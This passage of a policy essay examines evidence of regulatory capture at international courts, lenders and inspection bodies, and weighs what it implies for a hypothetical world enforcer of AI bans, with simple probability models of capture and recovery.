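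Judges might be better protected from capture than inspectors, since they serve fixed terms and decide cases in groups. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague has heard disputes between states since 1946. UN members elect the court's 15 judges to nine-year terms, and judges can be re-elected.

Posner and de Figueiredo (2005), in *Is the International Court of Justice Biased?*, found strong evidence that judges favor the states that appoint them. When a judge's home state was a party, the judge voted for it roughly nine times in ten. Judges also favored states about as wealthy as their own. Ma and Guo, in *An Empirical Study of the Voting Pattern of Judges*, also found that judges favored their home or appointing states in cases from 2005 to 2016.

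Judges' loyalty to their own states tends to cancel out, because a state that has no judge of its own nationality on the court may appoint one for the case. If each side has one loyal judge and the other 13 judges split 7 to 6, the final vote is 8 to 7 and the same side wins. Loyalty within a larger bloc of states is more dangerous because it cancels out less fully.

Dyevre (2025), in *Decision Making on the World Court*, looked for blocs in the court's non-unanimous votes up to January 2023. The judges divided mainly into pro-Western and anti-Western sides, as their home countries do in the UN General Assembly. Judges from more pro-Western states were less likely to favor anti-Western litigants. This doesn't prove that governments instruct their judges. A judge who grew up and trained in a country may share its view of the law, much as Kwak suggested regulators might come to share bankers'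 view of markets. The study also makes the court look more divided than it is, because it leaves out unanimous votes.

The court has also ruled against powerful states. In 1986 it found that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting armed rebels in Nicaragua and mining Nicaragua's harbors. The judges from the United States, Britain and Japan dissented on the main points, but those from France, Italy and Norway did not. By then the US government had stopped taking part in the case and withdrawn its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. It later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling for compliance.

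The record of the European Court of Human Rights is more encouraging. Erik Voeten, a political scientist, studied dissents there in *The Impartiality of International Judges* (2008) and found no evidence that judges systematically favored their countries' allies or cultural relatives. They differed mostly over how far the court should defer to governments in general. Judges from formerly communist countries were, if anything, harder on their own governments.

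Voeten did find some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to side with their own government. Judges then served six-year terms and needed their government's support for another. Since 2010 they have served a single nine-year term, which removes that reason for loyalty, though not the need to find a job afterwards. The court also usually decides cases in chambers of seven, so one loyal judge can change the result only when the other six are evenly split.

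The difference between the two courts may come as much from the cases they hear as from their rules. In most human rights cases, an individual challenges a government over a prison, a trial or a newspaper, and other countries have little at stake. The ICJ hears disputes over borders and wars, where a judge's home country is much more likely to care who wins.

### Disabling a court

Some governments that could not control an international court have tried to stop it from working. The World Trade Organization's Appellate Body had seven members and needed three to hear an appeal. Any country in the organization could block an appointment. The United States complained that the body missed its deadlines and invented obligations governments had never accepted, particularly on antidumping duties. In 2016 the Obama administration refused to reappoint a South Korean member because it objected to his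 rulings, and from 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment. In December 2019 two members' terms ended, leaving only one, and the body has been unable to hear new appeals since.

Some of the American complaints had merit, including the one about missed deadlines. But the body had not treated the United States unusually badly. President Trump's own economic advisers reported in 2018 that the United States had won 85.7 percent of the disputes it brought, slightly more than the world average of 84.4 percent. The Biden administration kept the block in place, so the policy did not depend on one president.

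A government that loses a World Trade Organization case can now block the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members. The United States did this in January 2023 after judges in several cases ruled against its steel and aluminum tariffs. The European Union, China and others have set up a substitute appeal court, but it binds only its members, and the United States has not joined.

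The United States cannot disable the International Criminal Court (ICC) in the same way, because it is not a member and has no vote over the court's judges. The court can prosecute war crimes, crimes against humanity and genocide committed by its members' nationals, or by anyone on its members' territory. The United States objects to the second power, which could apply to its troops. The dispute between the United States and the court grew worse after the court issued an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, in November 2024.

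In February 2025 President Trump signed an order allowing sanctions on staff of the International Criminal Court. The sanctions cut people off from American banks, cards and online services. On August 18, 2026, the US sanctioned two more officials under this order (Human Rights Watch, *US Sanctions 2 More International Criminal Court Officials*, 2026), the court's president, Tomoko Akane, and a senior trial lawyer (AFP, *ICC says US sanctions 'flagrant attack' on court independence*, 2026). Three judges are suing the US government to have the sanctions on them lifted (MLex, *International Criminal Court sanctioned by US as judges fight blacklisting*). The court's member states had to move their 2026 meeting from New York to The Hague, partly because sanctioned officials could not easily attend (ICC, *Twenty-fifth session of the Assembly of States Parties*, 2026).

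On October 9 the United States sanctioned the court itself. Secretary of State Marco Rubio promised to dismantle it "piece by piece" (AFP, *The US hits the ICC with sweeping sanctions*, 2026). The sanctions will punish companies and individuals who provide services to the court, which could cripple it, according to Van den Berg's *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). They take full effect on April 7, 2027, when a temporary license for dealing with the court expires. The State Department presented the delay as time for the court's members to address American concerns (Jimenez Martinez, *Regret Is Not a Defence*, 2026).

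So far the members have not adopted the American demands to limit the court's powers. On December 7, all 125 approved a resolution creating a contact group to seek an end to the sanctions, but the group cannot make decisions for the members (Reuters, *ICC states adopt resolution for trying to mitigate or delay US sanctions*, 2026). A few weeks earlier, Trump had joined President Xi Jinping of China and President Vladimir Putin of Russia, for whom the court has issued a warrant, in calling for the court to exempt sitting heads of state. These rival powers, which might have restrained one another, wanted the same thing. Several diplomats also told van den Berg in private that the court's power over the leaders of non-member states could be "clarified", which suggests that the pressure has had some effect.

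Its effect on the court's decisions is harder to judge. In April 2019, a week after the United States revoked the prosecutor's visa, judges refused to let her investigate war crimes in Afghanistan, where American forces were among the suspects. They said an investigation had little chance of success. Appeal judges overruled them in 2020, and the United States sanctioned the prosecutor that September. In 2021 her successor set aside the allegations against Americans, saying he had limited resources and the crimes of the Taliban and Islamic State were graver. Judges have since closed part of the investigation that could have covered US troops, according to a headline alongside Reuters' report. The decisions to refuse or narrow the investigation had respectable reasons, but they also gave the United States what it wanted. Like many of the domestic cases, the episode is consistent with both capture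 and honest judgment.

### Loans for votes

There are better statistics on lenders than on courts, because lenders make hundreds of comparable decisions. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) lends to governments in financial crises, usually on condition that they change their economic policies. The World Bank finances development projects. Each country's share of the votes in both is roughly proportional to the size of its economy, and the United States has the largest share, about a sixth at the IMF.

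The economists Axel Dreher and Jan-Egbert Sturm and the political scientist James Vreeland tested whether powerful members use these loans to buy support elsewhere. Ten of the 15 seats on the UN Security Council rotate among countries elected for two-year terms. Joining the Council does not make a country poorer or weaken its finances, so if it gets easier loans during its term, the most likely reason is that someone wants its vote. The results below come from their papers *Global Horse Trading* (2009), *Development Aid and International Politics* (2009) and *Politics and IMF Conditionality* (2015).

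| What they measured | Sample | Effect of a temporary Council seat |
|---|---|---|
| Taking part in an IMF program | 197 countries, 1951–2004 | More likely |
| Conditions attached to IMF loans | Up to 314 loans to 101 countries, 1992–2008 | About 30 percent fewer |
| Number of World Bank projects | 157 countries, 1970–2004 | More projects |
| Size of World Bank loans | The same countries | No clear effect |

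A Council member would face about 14 conditions in a program that would normally have 20. Countries do not win seats at random, and a well-connected government might do better both in UN elections and in loan negotiations. But the researchers controlled for lasting differences between countries, and it's hard to think of another reason why a country's treatment would improve just when it joins the Council.

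This is some of the best evidence of political influence over any international body, but it is weaker evidence of harm. Dreher, Vreeland and two colleagues later examined the World Bank's own ratings of its projects and found that those approved for Council members were generally no worse than others, though they were more likely to fail where the country already had heavy short-term debts. Some of the conditions the IMF dropped may also have been pointless. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, the influence is fairly pervasive, but the capture looks weak.

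Such influence appears to depend on the stakes. Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that the average developing country received about $16 million more a year in American aid while it sat on the Council, and about $45 million more in years when the Council was dealing with major crises.

Randall Stone, a political scientist, built a general theory on this pattern in *Controlling Institutions* (2011). International organizations have formal rules, which give smaller states a say, and informal practices, which let a leading state take over when it cares enough. Small states accept this because the organization is more useful with the leading state in it. The leading state usually holds back, since the others would leave if it always got its way. Stone's earlier study of 53 African countries in the 1990s found that the IMF punished broken promises less severely when the borrower had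 close ties to the United States, France or Britain. The IMF's staff had considerable freedom with other borrowers. In March 1996 the IMF agreed to lend Russia about $10 billion, three months before an election that Western governments badly wanted President Boris Yeltsin to win.

If Stone is right, a long record of fair decisions is weak evidence of how a body will behave in a crisis. Hundreds of loans can look fair on average even if the lender handles the few that matter most to a great power least honestly. A world enforcer would make fewer routine decisions from which to build such a record, and few decisions would have higher stakes than a finding that a major power was secretly building a banned AI system.

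A large borrower can influence a lender too. In 2017 the World Bank was asking its members for more capital, and China's support was important. A law firm hired by the bank reported in 2021 that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered the data in that year's ranking of business conditions, which lifted China from 85th place to 78th. Managers denied wrongdoing, but the bank abandoned the ranking. Investigators could read the emails in this case, which is unusual, and there is no way to know how many similar favors have left no trace.

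### Independence on paper and in practice

Writing better treaties may do little to prevent all this. In *Beyond Institutional Design* (2017), the political scientist Ranjit Lall used donor governments' assessments of more than 50 international organizations and found that those able to set their own agenda and make decisions without interference performed better. But their independence in practice had little to do with how much their founding rules gave them. It was greater where a body had allies outside its member governments, such as charities, companies and other international organizations, and where its work was too technical for governments to supervise closely.

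Lall compares two UN agencies in Rome that deal with hunger. The World Food Programme works with thousands of charities that help deliver its food and complain loudly when governments interfere, and assessors rate it highly. The Food and Agriculture Organization has had fewer such partners and lower ratings. The finding resembles Cuéllar's explanation of how alliances helped the FDA, but unlike his, it rests on a proper sample. But donor governments supplied the ratings and may prefer agencies that suit them, and an agency that performs well will find it easier to attract allies.

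But few of Lall's organizations threaten a great power's security, and allies seem to offer less protection to those that do. The whole European Union and many human rights groups support the ICC. This support has helped the court's members stand together, but it did not prevent the sanctions.

Russia has responded in the same way as the United States. In 2015 the Security Council set up a joint team with the OPCW to identify who was using chemical weapons in Syria. In October 2017 the team blamed Syria's government, Russia's ally, for a sarin attack on the town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia vetoed the renewal of the team's mandate, and the team closed that November. In 2024 Russia used its veto to end a UN panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea and had been investigating its arms shipments to Russia.

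Other governments got around Russia's veto on Syria by using the OPCW, where no country has a veto. In June 2018 its members voted by 82 to 24, over Russia's opposition, to let the organisation itself name the users of chemical weapons. The decision required a two-thirds majority, the same rule that had allowed the United States to remove Bustani. In 2020 the OPCW's new team blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks.

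In most of these conflicts, the officials reached a conclusion that a powerful state disliked, and the state then removed them, cut off their resources or acted without them. This fits Richard Posner's idea of capture as a war that the agency loses better than it fits Carpenter and Moss's definition, because closing a body does not direct it toward anything. It also suggests that subtler methods had failed, since a state that could get the findings it wanted would not need to attack the officials. But open conflicts are easier to notice than quiet influence. The IMF's softer terms for Council members caused no public fight, and they were discovered only because researchers could compare hundreds of loans.

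## Arguments for and against applying the evidence to a world enforcer

The international bodies that inspect and judge states today have little or no force of their own, so a powerful government that dislikes a finding can usually ignore it. A world enforcer would be built to prevent that. Carpenter and Moss wrote mainly about American agencies and did not extend their conclusions to such a body, but someone who wanted to might argue as follows:

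1. Capture is usually weak, so the public is still better off with the regulator than without it.
2. Safeguards are a large part of the reason.
3. A world enforcer could have safeguards that work about as well.
4. Strong capture of a world enforcer is therefore avoidable.

"Avoidable" here could mean that a world enforcer could escape strong capture or that it probably would. The premises might show that escape is possible, but creating an enforcer would be justified only if it were likely to escape strong capture for as long as it existed.

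### The three premises

Several well-documented cases support the first premise, including the FAA's certification of the 737 MAX and the IMF's easier terms for members of the Security Council. The old controls on airlines and trucking are the clearest exceptions, because the public gained when Congress removed them, as one would expect if capture was strong. Nobody has studied a representative sample of regulators, so "usually" is a guess. It is also a guess about agencies with limited power to do damage, such as the CAB, which could do little worse than make people overpay for flights.

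The second premise is harder to defend. The trial in Gujarat showed that a package of safeguards can make auditors far more honest, but few other safeguards have passed a comparable test. Capture may also stay weak for reasons unrelated to safeguards. Rival firms want different rules, and voters notice when their electricity bills rise. Outsiders, rather than any safeguard inside the agency, ended the CAB's protection of the airlines. If the surrounding society limits capture, rather than the safeguards, a world enforcer will not get the same benefit by copying an agency's internal rules.

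A world enforcer could copy some of those rules by assigning inspectors to AI developers at random, paying the inspectors from a central fund, repeating some of their tests without warning and restricting the jobs they take afterwards. These measures would help stop inspectors from favouring developers, but they would do less to stop a director from favouring a powerful government, which the record of international bodies suggests is the greater danger. A world enforcer would also have to act on its inspectors' reports itself, whereas Gujarat had a separate regulator to do this. Honest reports would therefore achieve little if the enforcer's leaders chose to ignore them.

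### No higher authority and no rival

The standard vocabulary for this worry comes from *What is a Singleton?* (2005), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A world enforcer with a short list of rules would not need all these powers, but would need to defeat anyone who tried to stop it from enforcing the rules. Bostrom allows for a singleton this modest. His example is a superintelligent machine that acts only as a "subtle enforcer" of a few background conditions and is almost undetectable in daily life.

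Bostrom thinks a singleton could turn out well or badly. A good one could stop arms races that individual states cannot stop by themselves. But a bad one would escape the pressures on a badly run state today. Competitors may overtake such a state, other states may intervene, its people may leave, and the example of better-run countries may inspire reform. A good singleton could preserve some variety by letting its regions live differently, but only for as long as it chose to.

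Airline regulation illustrates why outside comparisons matter. Senator Kennedy's investigators could show that the Civil Aeronautics Board kept fares high, because they could point to fares on flights within California and Texas, which the board did not control. If the board had controlled every flight in the world, they would have had no such comparison, and its defenders could have replied that flying was simply expensive.

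The legal scholar Ilya Somin makes a political version of the argument in an essay for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. People who suffer under a national government can "vote with their feet", but nobody can emigrate from a world government. Somin also expects voters' ignorance to be a bigger problem under a world government than in national democracies. The point about emigration applies less to an enforcer with a narrow remit. Few people would need to flee a ban on certain AI systems, and the main reason for a worldwide ban is to stop developers from escaping it by moving abroad.

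The economist Robin Hanson is more concerned about decay. In *Will World Government Rot?*, he points out that empires have repeatedly risen and fallen, and that strict regulation raised the cost of nuclear power and held the industry back. In *The World Forager Elite*, he asks why dozens of countries that ought to compete with one another made such similar choices about nuclear power. He thinks the major powers may have pressed other countries to limit it because it is close to weapons technology, but also that elites around the world tend to adopt the same opinions. If he is right, having many national regulators is already a weaker safeguard than it looks, and the world would lose less by relying on one. Still, a world enforcer would exist to stop any country from departing from the shared policy, and a single such departure can show other countries what they are missing.

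In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, policy researcher Dean Ball argues against a central AI regulator. He objects that people who value competition elsewhere assume regulation must be a monopoly. He proposes that a government commission license several private regulators and let AI developers choose among them. Developers that joined would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. Developers might all pick the most lenient regulator, as banks sometimes have. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's license, and every developer that regulator had certified would then lose its protection.

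This design still needs an honest commission at the top, much as Laffont and Tirole's model needs an honest Congress. Ball also intends the design for the United States while advanced AI is arriving. He thinks the world may need a quite different system afterwards and that nobody can predict what it should be. He writes that there is "currently no path to achieving" international governance. His objection to monopoly would apply to a world enforcer, but he does not consider an enforcer that governments might set up later with only a few rules to enforce.

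### The prize and the use of force

A world enforcer would control a larger prize than any domestic regulator. If a ban kept a powerful AI system from everyone else, the one developer or government that could secretly break the ban would gain an enormous advantage. As Becker's theory predicts, a large prize also gives the potential losers more reason to resist. Governments are much better organized than airline passengers, but they can resist only if they find out in time.

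The enforcer's ability to use force matters more than how much someone could gain by capturing it. If a captured enforcer merely overlooked some developers' breaches, the world would be roughly as well off as it would have been without an enforcer, or a little worse off if people had trusted the ban and taken fewer precautions of their own. But whoever controlled the enforcer might instead turn its inspectors and weapons against their rivals. The loss from capture, C in Moss and Carpenter's inequality, could then exceed the whole benefit of the ban. Studies of regulators contain almost no evidence about this kind of failure, because the agencies they cover have no military forces.

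The economist Bryan Caplan considered the extreme case, a totalitarian world government. In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), a chapter of a book that Bostrom co-edited, he gave a 5 percent chance that one will emerge within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more. Summarizing his reasoning on the blog Econlib (2005), he argued that a totalitarian regime lasts only if its future leaders stay loyal to its ideas, so it has to shield them from demoralizing outside influences. It cannot do this completely without falling behind freer rivals. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so it could isolate its future leaders without falling behind.

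Caplan therefore warns people who want the world to unite against threats to humanity that "unification itself is the greater threat". In a later post on Econlib (2008), however, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea.

Caplan's 5 percent chance, spread evenly over a thousand years, is about 0.005 percent a year. But his estimate includes all the futures in which no world government ever forms, so it doesn't measure how risky one would be. Totalitarian rule is also just one form that strong capture could take. An enforcer could do more harm than good while most people's lives went on much as before.

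### What happens if capture cannot be reversed

Domestic capture has often ended, and the optimistic argument depends on this more than its premises suggest. Suppose that an honest enforcer has a chance p each year of falling to strong capture, and that a captured one has a chance r each year of becoming honest again. Let s be the share of time that it spends captured. In the long run, falls and recoveries must balance, which gives

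(1 − s)p = sr

s = p/(p + r)

The chance of getting through a century without any capture is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰.

| Yearly chance of capture (p) | Yearly chance of recovery (r) | Average length of a capture | Long-run share of time captured | Chance of a century without capture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 years | 9% | 37% |
| 1% | 2.5% | 40 years | 29% | 37% |
| 1% | 0 | permanent | 100% | 37% |
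| 0.1% | 10% | 10 years | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0 | permanent | 100% | 90% |

These chances are invented, although 40 years is roughly how long the controls on airlines and trucking lasted. Recovery only shortens each capture, so it does not make a century without capture any more likely. Without recovery, even a small yearly chance of capture eventually leads to permanent capture. At 1 percent a year, capture becomes more likely than not after about 69 years, and at 0.1 percent after nearly 700.

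The domestic record comes almost entirely from cases where r is well above zero. Presidents, legislatures and voters could correct an American agency, even if it took them decades. A low rate of strong capture is reassuring when correction is possible, but the same rate would be alarming for an enforcer that nobody could correct.

Advanced AI could bring r close to zero. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022) that an institution run by AI systems could store an exact record of its goals, keep many copies and check each new system against the record. AI officials would not have to age and die, so Caplan's succession problem would largely disappear. If no outside power could overthrow such an institution, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue the same goals for millions of years or longer. This assumes that people learn to give AI systems the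 goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

The same methods could preserve an honest enforcer or a captured one. If AI cut both chances in the table's first row to a tenth of their values, p would be 0.1 percent and r 1 percent. In the long run, the enforcer would still spend 9 percent of its time captured, but captures would be rarer and would last a century on average instead of a decade.

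The outlook is better if p keeps falling. Suppose recovery is impossible, and p starts at 1 percent and drops by a tenth of its value every year as the enforcer becomes harder to corrupt. The chance that the enforcer is never captured is then about 90 percent, however long it lasts, and about two-thirds of the risk comes in the first ten years. The early years would therefore matter far more than for an ordinary agency, which can start badly and improve.

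In *Beware Competent World Govt*, Hanson raises the related worry that futarchy, a system he has long promoted, could make a world government with bad goals competent enough to prevent the rise of rivals. Under futarchy, people choose goals and betting markets predict which policies would achieve them. He argues that existing forms of government are not up to managing a whole world, so a world government that used them would probably not last long. In the terms used here, their incompetence keeps r high.

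None of these writers uses research on capture to estimate how likely a world enforcer is to be captured or how long the capture would last. Ball comes closest, citing Stigler, Laffont and Tirole, and Carpenter and Moss's volume, but only to explain how capture arises. Hanson relies on fallen empires and overregulated industries, and Caplan on the history of totalitarian states. Bostrom has warned that a special interest group might capture a world government and never let anyone try an alternative, but he offers no evidence on how often regulators are captured. Finnveden and colleagues ask how long an institution could last, whoever controlled it. The debate about world government has so far made little use of research on capture, which is the most relevant evidence, though most of it covers bodies that somebody else could correct.

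### Narrow, watched, divided or temporary

Supporters of a world enforcer can reply that good design would make up for some of the missing safeguards. A narrow mandate should make capture easier to see, because whether a laboratory has built a forbidden system is mostly a question of fact, while deciding whether an airline fare serves the public takes judgment. The founding treaty could also state the public interest in a few lines, which would make Carpenter and Moss's test easier to apply.

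The rules would still have to keep up with the technology. Ball points out that many regulatory thresholds for advanced AI would have missed the first "reasoning" models, although these were plainly among the most capable. Someone would have to keep revising the list of forbidden systems, and each revision could help some developers and hurt others. Mandates also tend to grow. According to an essay on the dangers of world government from the Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have expanded greatly despite their federal constitutions, and constitutional limits often fail in a crisis.

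Many governments would also watch the enforcer closely. Some have satellites and intelligence services, so they could check its findings, which airline passengers could never do with the CAB's. The IAEA's reports on Iraq in 2003 suggest that inspectors under such scrutiny can stand up to their most powerful member, but the OPCW's dismissal of José Bustani suggests that governments may see an injustice and still abstain from the vote. Scrutiny also achieves little if governments can't act on what they find. If the enforcer held the only force strong enough to stop a great power, they might have no way to stop the enforcer.

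Dividing the enforcer into several bodies could help, depending on which of them must agree before it acts. Suppose there are three bodies, each with an independent 10 percent chance of being captured. The chance that all three are captured is 0.1 percent, but the chance that at least one is captured is 27 percent. If all three must approve every action, nobody is likely to gain control of the enforcer's weapons, but a developer who wins over one body can break the rules without being punished. If any one of them can act alone, developers will find it hard to escape punishment, but misuse of force becomes much more likely. A better design might let any one body order an inspection but require all three to approve the use of force, because a needless inspection does far less harm than a needless attack.

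Bostrom has suggested a similar arrangement for surveillance, in which several independent parties must give permission before anyone can use the system. Such arrangements work best if different people control each part. If one great power could pressure all three bodies, or if their leaders all shared the opinions of Hanson's world elite, dividing the enforcer would add little protection.

Banking has a looser division, in which the Basel Committee sets standards for banks and national supervisors apply them, so there is no single global regulator (Mehta 2026). *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a similar system for the AI that developers use internally. National bodies would share reports in a common format, and controls could tighten automatically when a model's test result crossed a limit announced in advance. Automatic limits would leave officials with fewer favors to grant. But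 the system depends on each country supervising its own developers honestly, and a ban on a very dangerous technology could fail because of one lenient country. Mehta also acknowledges that established arrangements change with politics. In 2023 the United States tightened its process for identifying financial firms whose failure would endanger the whole system, and in 2026 it proposed partly reversing the change.

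Finally, the enforcer could have an expiry date. If the chance of capture is 1 percent a year, an enforcer with a 20-year term has an 82 percent chance of completing it without capture. But each renewal would give powerful parties a chance to bargain, as drug companies do over the FDA's fees, or to close the enforcer, as Russia closed the team investigating chemical attacks in Syria.

An expiry date also works only if someone can enforce it. If the enforcer borrowed its forces from member states, those states could disband it, but a great power could also refuse to help or obey it. If it had its own forces, it could act against a great power, but it could also ignore its expiry date. Governments could compromise, for example by having several states control the forces jointly, but making the enforcer easier for them to stop would also make it less able to act against them.

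### When the alternative is a catastrophe

Even a badly captured enforcer might be worth having if the alternative were bad enough. In a later paper, which Hanson discusses in his post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom proposed that there may be a level of technology at which civilization is almost certain to be destroyed unless the world has much stronger policing or global governance. In one of his examples, anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Bostrom does not claim the real world is vulnerable in this way. If it is, he thinks global institutions would need to solve only the most dangerous problems, such as arms races in weapons of mass destruction, which would suit an enforcer with a narrow mandate.

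An invented example shows how even pervasive capture could then be weak. Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the next century is 20 percent with no enforcer, 2 percent with an honest one, and 15 percent with a captured one that overlooks its patrons' breaches. Count a catastrophe as a loss of 100 and the cost of running the enforcer as 1. An honest enforcer provides a benefit of 18. Capture destroys 13 of this, but

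18 − 1 − 13 = 4

so the world is still better off than with no enforcer at all.

Now suppose that the captured enforcer has a chance x of becoming a lasting tyranny, which would be as bad as the catastrophe. The remaining benefit is 4 − 100x, so the capture is strong if x is more than 4 percent. If the original danger were 5 percent instead of 20, and the enforcer reduced it in the same proportions, the capture would be strong if x were more than 0.25 percent.

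The strength of the reply therefore depends on how accurate the estimate of the danger is, and people who want a powerful enforcer have a reason to exaggerate it. Caplan fears that "overblown doomsday worries" will become the excuse for world government. Hanson objects more generally to basing policy on extreme cases, because it is very hard to compare the unlikely disasters that more government would prevent with those it would cause. In 2018 he also doubted that small groups were becoming able to do more damage, because he had seen no data showing it. That was before the current generation of AI, so the lack of such data then is weak evidence about the danger now.

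The example also assumes the only alternative to an enforcer is doing nothing. Suppose a network of national regulators could cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 12 percent, also at a cost of 1. The network would be worth 7. If η, the threshold in Moss and Carpenter's inequality, is the value of the next best option, it is now 7. The captured enforcer is worth only 4, so the capture counts as strong even with no risk of tyranny.

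An honest enforcer would be worth 17, much more than the network. If the enforcer is either honest or captured for the whole century, it is a better choice than the network as long as its chance of capture is below 77 percent. If a captured enforcer also has a 10 percent chance of becoming a tyranny, its value falls from 4 to −6, and the enforcer is the better choice only if its chance of capture is below 43 percent.
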